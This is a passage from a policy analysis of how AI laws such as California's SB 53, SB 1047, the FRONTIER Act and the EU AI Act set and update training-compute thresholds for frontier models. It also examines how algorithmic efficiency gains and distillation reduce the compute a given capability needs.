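SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can adopt a recommendation. The department's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, quotes the standard it must apply: the definitions should accurately reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

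The department has not yet had to report. In August 2026, California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed deadlines from 2027 to 2030 and no filed report.

Any change would also take time after the department recommends it. If the department recommended a lower threshold on January 1, 2027, the legislature could pass a bill by the end of its session in September. If the governor signed the bill that autumn, it would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 53 does not require the legislature to act on the recommendation, vote on it or give reasons.

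The department may recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but the wording of its task favors raising it. It must advise on how to define a frontier model so that the term applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading models of 2027 use 10^27 operations, an official who reads this phrase literally could conclude that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is no longer at the frontier and recommend a threshold of 10^27. To recommend a decrease, an official would have to show that some model trained with less than 10^26 operations had reached the frontier, even though a model trained with that little compute can be dangerous while still far behind the frontier.

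Even so, California would have a yearly public report that can recommend a lower threshold, while the FRONTIER Act does not provide Congress with one. A California legislator can introduce the department's proposal as a bill.

### Two versions of SB 1047

SB 1047 contained two quite different solutions over its history. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26-operation model *of 2024* on common benchmarks. If better methods in 2027 needed only a quarter of the compute to reach that performance, the bill would have covered a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations without an agency having to issue a regulation.

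The clause had its own weaknesses. A developer would have had to predict its model's performance before training it and choose the benchmarks for the comparison. The standard was also fixed at 2024 performance, so the law would have kept covering that level of ability after it became ordinary and perhaps proved harmless. An agency might have lacked the authority to help developers by publishing an equivalent compute figure each year. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes this point about a federal statute with the same wording, noting that after *Loper Bright* a court need not accept an agency's claim that Congress implicitly gave it a power.

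After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. From January 1, 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute number by regulation and, according to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database, updated the definition every year. If the agency missed the 2027 date, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency would also have reset a separate threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models. That threshold started at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

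The agency could have moved the compute number in either direction, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million. Because a model had to pass both tests, the spending test would have set a minimum that the agency could not get below:

lowest compute covered = the agency's number, or $100 million ÷ price per operation, whichever is higher

Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the agency cut the compute threshold to 10^25. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so the law would still not cover it. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The law would now cover fewer models than it did at the start, even though the agency had cut the compute threshold tenfold.

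LawAI later told California's policy working group that the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. In fact, the bill also allowed the compute threshold to be updated. LawAI's description was close to accurate for reductions, though, because the spending test would have cancelled most of the effect of a lower threshold. A legislator who changed "increase" to "increase or decrease" in the FRONTIER Act would need to check whether a spending test would do the same there. That bill's lowest tier has no spending test, so lowering its compute threshold would have an immediate effect.

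### Federal proposals that leave more to officials

President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department much wider discretion than any of the California texts. The order required the department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department defined those conditions. In principle the department could have lowered the number or chosen a measure other than compute.

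H.R. 9363, another of Representative Obernolte's bills, would go further in that direction. It would give a federal center for AI standards a statutory basis for five years and let the center's director decide which developers count as frontier developers. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The director could respond quickly to a dangerous model trained with little compute because the bill sets no number to amend. But reporting would be voluntary, the director could not regulate or penalize anyone, and the government could not use the information companies share to regulate them. Congress risks little by letting an official choose the threshold when the choice has so few legal consequences. The director might learn about a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but could not require its developer to do anything.

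Broad discretion is more open to legal challenge in a law that imposes real duties. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to authorize an agency clearly before it exercises power over a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, and then a new kind of AI reaches the highest level of capability with little training compute. If the agency switched to a capability threshold, developers could argue that Congress had never clearly authorized the wider regime, and a court might agree. A power to adjust only the compute number would be easier to defend, but it might prevent the agency from considering anything else. Congress could reduce both risks by listing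 the permitted measures in the statute and letting the agency raise or lower the threshold for each.

Two more federal proposals would impose heavier requirements on developers of covered models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is not yet clear how either proposal would update its definition of a covered model. An outdated threshold would do more harm in the MONITOR Act than in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because a developer whose model fell outside the definition would avoid a safety approval requirement rather than just a reporting requirement.

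### The dispute over starting at 10^25

A legislature that expects the necessary compute to fall can also start with a lower threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed this to the U.S. government in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply federal rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Either amount would be enough, whereas the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both.

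Anthropic argues that AI abilities are rising so fast that the transparency duties in state laws no longer suffice. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system. The company wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, within limits that protect innovation. The published summary defends this scope as a whole and gives no separate reason for choosing 10^25 over 10^26. One advantage of the lower threshold is that it would still cover a dangerous model after a tenfold gain in efficiency had cut its training compute from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^25.

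David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations on November 30, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. Sacks pointed out that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times as many, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Rules written for the most advanced systems would therefore also apply to developers of much weaker ones. Large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups, so the rules could protect established companies, including Anthropic, from competition.

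Sacks is right that a start-up could reach 10^25 operations. By Heim and Koessler's figures, about 1,000 A100 chips running at full speed would perform that many in a year, and newer chips would take less time. His objection would be strong if Congress adopted this threshold without the revenue and research spending tests. But under Anthropic's proposal, a company with $100 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would have no duties, whatever the size of its model. A company that meets one of the tests may still be smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it can surely pay for a safety report. Sacks's comparison with the leading models also doesn't establish whether a model at 10^25 could do serious harm, and the case for a lower threshold depends on that.

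The money tests also create a gap. Anthropic's rules would exempt a small company that found a very cheap way to train a dangerous model, even if the model used more than 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act would make the same company report on its model if the model used more than 10^26. The FRONTIER Act therefore deals better with a small company's very large model, although Anthropic's proposal is better at covering efficient models from large companies.

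In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it "remarkably rigid". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the outside evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and because the bill would displace state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make the rules stricter. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

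This criticism is about safety standards, not the compute number, but it applies to any law that starts with a low threshold and has no way to change it. Starting at 10^25 instead of 10^26 gives a law a tenfold margin, which lasts only until efficiency has improved tenfold. After that, the law has the same problem as one that began at 10^26.

### Designing a power to update

LawAI called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" in its 2025 comments to the California working group. It also took seriously the objections to giving agencies discretion. Companies fear sudden changes that upset their plans, and legislators fear that an agency will extend the law to things they never meant to regulate. State agencies may also lack the staff or knowledge to set a sensible threshold.

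LawAI's remedy for overreach is a purpose clause, which limits what later updates to the statute may cover. Its example would allow an agency to add only models that are the most advanced so far in at least one domain or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Under that clause, an agency could lower a compute threshold to cover a model that was trained with little compute but helps with biological weapons, but it could not extend the law to ordinary chatbots. Legislators could also prohibit updates that would multiply the number of regulated models many times over. Either limit would address the concern for small developers that seems to lie behind the FRONTIER Act's raise-only clause, while still allowing the threshold to be lowered.

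LawAI recommends reviewing thresholds at regular intervals under a fixed procedure, so that changes are predictable, and having enough staff to make a quick change between reviews when necessary. It also says the legislature should assign updates to a body with access to technical experts and the relevant data. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this advice, but its reporting duties would give the Under Secretary no data on models below 10^26 operations, where the need for a lower threshold would first appear.

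LawAI also suggests that developers could earn exemptions from some duties if, after months of public use, their model had not materially contributed to the risk in question. A regulator could then deal with an over-inclusive threshold one model at a time, much as the Commission can through rebuttal, and would have less reason to raise it for everyone.

The procedures differ in how quickly they work and in who can stop a change:

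| Procedure | Direction | Steps before a change takes effect | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | Either | Consultation with national experts, then three to six months for objections | European Parliament or Council |
| EU designation of a single model | Adds models below the threshold | Commission decision under Annex XIII | EU courts, if the developer sues |
| California SB 53 | Either | Yearly advice, then an ordinary bill | Either house, or the governor unless two thirds of each house override |
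| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Either for compute, but the $100 million test stays | Yearly regulations from 2027 | State courts, or the legislature by a new statute |
| H.R. 9363 (bill) | Either | Decision by the center's director | Congress, by a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Up, and perhaps back down to 10^26 | Notice and comment, then 180 days | Federal courts, or Congress with the President's signature |

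In theory, EU designation is the fastest way to bring a dangerous model under a binding law, because the Commission can do it without changing a general rule. American rulemaking is slower. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that notice and comment takes several months to several years, and review by the White House's regulatory office typically adds several months for economically significant rules. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the process in the statute, and it could write a faster procedure for lowering a threshold in response to an urgent danger.

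Who can block a change often matters more than the number of months, because blocking leaves the old threshold in place. In Europe, opponents would need a majority in Parliament or the Council to stop the Commission from lowering the threshold. In California, raising or lowering the threshold takes majorities in both houses and the governor's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a change would need Congress's approval only if it set the threshold below 10^26.

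## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a given capability needs

A regulator would need a threshold below 10^26 operations only if developers could build dangerous models with less compute than that. How soon they can depends largely on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates suggest that efficiency has improved about two- to threefold a year, and the leading companies are rumored to have improved it by as much as tenfold a year. Most of the evidence comes from training runs far smaller than 10^26 operations.

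### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the compute that a capability needs falls as follows:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ a^t

Here *a* is the yearly efficiency factor. At a = 3, developers need a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two. Rearranging the formula gives the time until a capability falls to a threshold:

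t = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(a)

Suppose a model needs 10^27 training operations today to carry out a large cyberattack, ten times the American threshold. If the requirement falls threefold each year (a = 3), it reaches 10^26 in log(10) ÷ log(3), or about 2.1 years, and at a = 10 it takes one year. For a capability that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today, the requirement would fall to the threshold in less than eight months at a = 3.

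In the two years that the FRONTIER Act allows between reviews, the compute needed for a capability would fall by a factor of 9 at a = 3 and by a factor of 100 at a = 10. The tenfold margin in Anthropic's proposal would last 2.1 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster one.

The formula is a simplification, because *a* differs between capabilities and between developers, and it changes over time.

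### Where the savings come from

The largest known reduction in compute came from a change in architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside a model. Before 2017, many language models used an architecture called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, relates all the tokens in a passage to each other at once, so many chips can share the work.

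Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used figures from the original transformer paper to work out its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = compute with the old method ÷ compute with the new method, at equal performance

The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train. A small transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times fewer. In a similar comparison, a larger transformer needed about 52 times fewer operations.

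A newer architecture, the mixture of experts, divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Sanderson and colleagues, one such model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute. They also compare DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. This suggests an efficiency gain of about 11 times, although the models differed in more than architecture. A gain of that size would let a developer match the 3.6 × 10^25-operation example model from the first section with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold.

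Many other improvements are small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed components of a small transformer one at a time and measured the compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Better optimizers, which adjust a model's parameters during training, and better normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a stable range, each saved less than half the compute. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, made almost no difference.

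These gains also overlap. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gives 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9× when they combined the techniques. A regulator therefore can't estimate *a* by multiplying the published gains of individual techniques.

Developers can save some compute without a new technique by dividing it better between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with 6 × 10^23 operations can train 200 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or 70 billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which is known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues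 estimate that this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice.

Better data may have contributed more to efficiency in recent years than better model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, to train small models, which were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

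### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate of the overall rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results on two standard collections of English text, for models published between 2012 and 2023. Of the models they analyzed, 103 were transformers and 127 were older designs. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its number of parameters, training tokens and year of publication. They measure algorithmic progress as the effect of the year when size and data are held constant.

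"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In the formula, this makes *a* 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. A tenfold fall would take 2.2 years at the central estimate, and 1.4 or 3.9 years at the ends of the interval.

Developers trained newer models with both better methods and far more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The interval may not capture this weakness in the method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for it could reduce the total estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The estimate also stops in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

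### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Ho and colleagues found a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce it by combining the gains from individual improvements, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models, even after including other researchers' estimates for data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts. They argue that the most important improvements save more compute as training runs grow.

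They tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, gives the transformer an advantage of about 350 times. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for the smaller improvements gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. A 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years would be about 2.5-fold a year, so the yearly rates are much closer than the totals.

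However, the extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for small models are more reliable because they measured those gains directly. They estimate that, at 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about twentyfold over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

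Sanderson and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with two sizes of a small, publicly available language model. Improvements they call compute-independent, because they help at any size, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Compute-dependent improvements made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew.

Scale dependence also explains why researchers disagree about the transformer. Ho and colleagues credited it with about a sevenfold efficiency gain, or a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of progress to it. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their figure would be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute productively.

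| Estimate | Training compute | Yearly factor *a* | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Many sizes | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023, extrapolated | Rising to 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 10^16 | About 1.3 | About 8 |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 10^19 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The last column applies each rate to a future tenfold fall. The yearly factors for the two smallest scales come from dividing the total gains evenly over the years.

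Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have benefited more from algorithmic progress than small ones. This difference does little to keep dangerous capabilities above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so it does not make a fixed threshold much safer than the formula suggests. A developer can stay below 10^26 and still be large by the standard of these experiments. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is thousands of times larger than the 2023 models in the extrapolation, and a company with enough hardware to train it can use nearly every improvement that works at large scale.

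It does suggest that the decline will slow as it continues. A capability might fall from 10^27 to 10^26 operations in two years but take much longer to fall from 10^23 to 10^22, because better methods help less at that scale. University laboratories and young companies working at 10^22 are therefore unlikely to reach today's most dangerous capabilities soon through better algorithms alone. That weakens the main argument for the raise-only clause, since a regulator could spend some years lowering the threshold to as little as 10^25 as dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, without covering the smallest developers.

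Better data is the main exception. Patel and Han measured a twelvefold gain at only 10^19 operations, using collections anyone can download, so small developers can benefit too.

### Why the starting point of the measurement matters

Gundlach and colleagues point out that the rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and changes nothing else. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them increases with scale. Compared with ordinary transformers, its models are always about twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. A regulator who put the 63% into the formula would conclude that today's capabilities needed less compute each year, even though no one had invented a better algorithm.

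The efficiency gain a company calculates may also depend on how much compute it used to train the model it measures. Tom Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3 times. If it had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the model would have been weaker, and the old methods could have matched it with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations based on the newest and largest model.

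A legislator needs to know how much compute the 2026 methods need to match the 2025 model, which neither number quite measures. If the gain in Davidson's example keeps shrinking with scale at the same rate, the 2026 methods need about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, a gain of 2.1. At 2.1 a year, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over three years, compared with just under two at the company's figure of 3.3. Rumors of a = 10 are therefore a poor basis for predicting when the compute needed for a known capability will fall below 10^26 operations, even if the companies calculate the number correctly for their own purposes.

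### Catching up with a known capability

The compute needed for a known capability may also fall faster than these calculations suggest. The first company to reach a capability usually aims for the best possible model rather than minimizing compute. Later companies know that the capability is achievable, can read about some of the methods and can choose training data to produce it. They may also train on the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

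Comparing a first model with its later imitators can give very high but erratic values of *a*. Suppose the first company to reach a benchmark score has poor methods and uses 5 × 10^25 operations, when a competent rival could have done it with 10^25. If a later model reaches the same score with 2 × 10^24, efficiency seems to have improved 25-fold, although the best available methods improved only fivefold. Using many models and several levels of performance reduces this problem but does not remove it.

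A compute threshold still has to deal with developers who are catching up. Once the leading companies have shown that a model can find serious software vulnerabilities, other developers will try to build one more cheaply. Small developers have the most to gain because they can copy solutions they could not have afforded to discover. A fixed threshold is therefore likely to fail first for dangers that regulators already know about from larger models.

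The choice of test affects the estimates too. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary English, and Patel and Han used mostly multiple-choice questions. Neither measure shows how much compute a model needs to help someone make a pathogen. A company that selected its training data for one subject might reach a dangerous level of capability in that subject with much less compute than a better general model would need. The FRONTIER Act's single compute threshold has to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the compute needed for each may fall at a different rate.

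### What capability indices add

Recent measures of capability cover more than text prediction. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. It compares this with data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of tasks models can complete began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

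Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration in three of four metrics. The fourth, based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML V2, rose in a straight line. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there stayed steady because companies had not directed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

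To estimate *a*, a researcher has to compare the training compute of models that reach the same score in different years. A rising index isn't enough, because a company can also improve its score with a larger training run or by letting the model compute longer before it answers. In 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI made a related calculation for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg found that the switch to reasoning was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, although each answer then takes more compute. If that is right, this one change in method was equivalent to 2.1 years of progress at *a* = 3. A regulator relying on a yearly average would have little warning of such a jump.

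### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of how well the company's base models, meaning models before any later refinement, predict text they have not seen. He argues that tracking progress at this task is key to understanding progress in AI, and that developers should adopt it as a common measure.

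The measure is the loss, or log-perplexity. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability given to the correct token)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39. Both numbers fall as the model's predictions improve.

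In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The exact ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

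It does not follow that *a* has become seven times larger. Loss depends on both compute and efficiency, in a relationship that researchers usually write as:

loss = minimum possible loss + k ÷ (compute × efficiency)^b

The constants k and b come from experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured b at about 0.09 for their transformers. With that value, using ten times the compute or making the methods ten times as efficient reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about a fifth. If a company reports a reduction of a fifth, it may have used ten times the compute with its old methods, and a given capability still needs as much compute as before. Or it may have used the same compute with better methods, and a given capability now needs a tenth as much. OpenAI's chart shows loss by release date, so an outsider would also need each model's training compute to tell these cases apart.

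In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, offers an explanation that doesn't require lasting acceleration. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have solved its training problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used a large amount of unused computing power over the next five or six months. gw does not claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

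If ordinary progress at a = 3 had accumulated for two years, one release could show a ninefold gain. A regulator who measured only 2026 would greatly overestimate how fast the compute needed was falling, while one who measured only 2024 and 2025 would have seen almost no decline. Evidence from another company partly supports gw's account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR saw Anthropic's loss also fall faster in 2026, but that the change was less distinct, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept improving while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the curves show only how each company's progress changed over time.

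The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more abrupt. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape could be an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

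Loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. OpenAI's base models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its finished products became far more capable. A regulator relying on loss alone would have missed most of that progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

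In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much open-weight reasoning models improve in ways that pretraining loss does not measure. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from something that pretraining loss does not measure. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

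Techkoll reports that two broader measures, the Epoch index and METR's own capability index, have so far shown no break coinciding with the sharp change in OpenAI's loss in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to solve a problem, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores when loss barely changes. If they are right, better reasoning drove progress before 2026 and better pretraining has contributed more since, with no sudden change in overall progress.

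The loss record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how much less compute a known capability now needs. A company could measure that directly by training a series of smaller models with its current methods and finding the smallest that matches last year's model on a dangerous task. Dividing the compute used to train last year's model by the compute used to train the smaller one would give *a* for that task. A regulator could use this measurement to tell when the 10^26 threshold had become too high.

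## Distillation and the compute that goes uncounted

Distillation lets a developer reproduce a known capability without waiting for better algorithms. It transfers much of the ability of a stronger model (the teacher) to a smaller one (the student) for a fraction of the compute. EU guidance expressly excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total, and the American laws probably do too. A student can therefore be nearly as capable as a regulated model while its official compute figure stays far below the threshold.

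### How a student learns from a teacher

Ordinary pretraining corrects a model's prediction toward the one token that actually followed. In distillation, the teacher processes the same text and gives a probability to every possible next token. After "The engine would not", it might give 80% to "start", 8% to "turn" and 3% to "run". The student learns to reproduce all of these figures, which contain more information than the single right answer. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine the two kinds of training in one formula:

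student's loss = (1 − λ) × error on the actual next token + λ × distance from the teacher's probabilities

At λ = 0 this is ordinary pretraining, and at λ = 1, the setting for the main experiments, the student learns only from the teacher.

Companies that sell access to a closed model rarely reveal these probabilities in full, so outside developers usually train on the model's written answers. They send the teacher many questions, discard the answers that fail a check and fine-tune the student on the rest. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a teacher's output as the dominant first stage in transferring abilities from leading models to smaller ones that operate software tools. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities at each token, so the training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

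### A worked count

Suppose the teacher has one trillion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the American threshold. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 11 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is 1% of the teacher's training compute. The developer had the teacher generate one trillion tokens and kept the best 100 billion, which became part of the student's 11 trillion training tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating the full trillion took another 2 × 10^24 operations.

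| What the total includes | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (U.S.)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus generating the text the developer kept | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus generating the text it discarded | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 2.04 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Here only the teacher's training affects the student's legal status. The compute used to generate text matters more when the teacher produces all of the student's training data. Generating all 11 trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10^25 operations, eleven times as many as the student's training, and the combined 2.4 × 10^25 would exceed the EU threshold. Generating a token takes more compute than training the student on it whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

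Distillation does not always save compute overall. Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted an equation that predicts the student's loss. They found that a developer who must train a teacher for a single student is better off training the small model in the ordinary way. Distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size. The saving comes from reusing the compute that trained the teacher, and a legal total limited to the student's own training leaves that compute out.

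### How much ability the student acquires

DeepSeek released the best-known example in January 2025, when it published its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller students. It made the students by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems. The student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and the one with 7 billion solved 55.5%. DeepSeek also trained the larger student's base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that version solved 47.0%.

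The distillation took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. Its base model, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. DeepSeek had used about as much to pretrain R1's base model, so the teacher was also far below the American threshold. R1 shows how little compute it can take to pass reasoning ability from one model to another, but none of these students was exempt from a duty that applied to its teacher.

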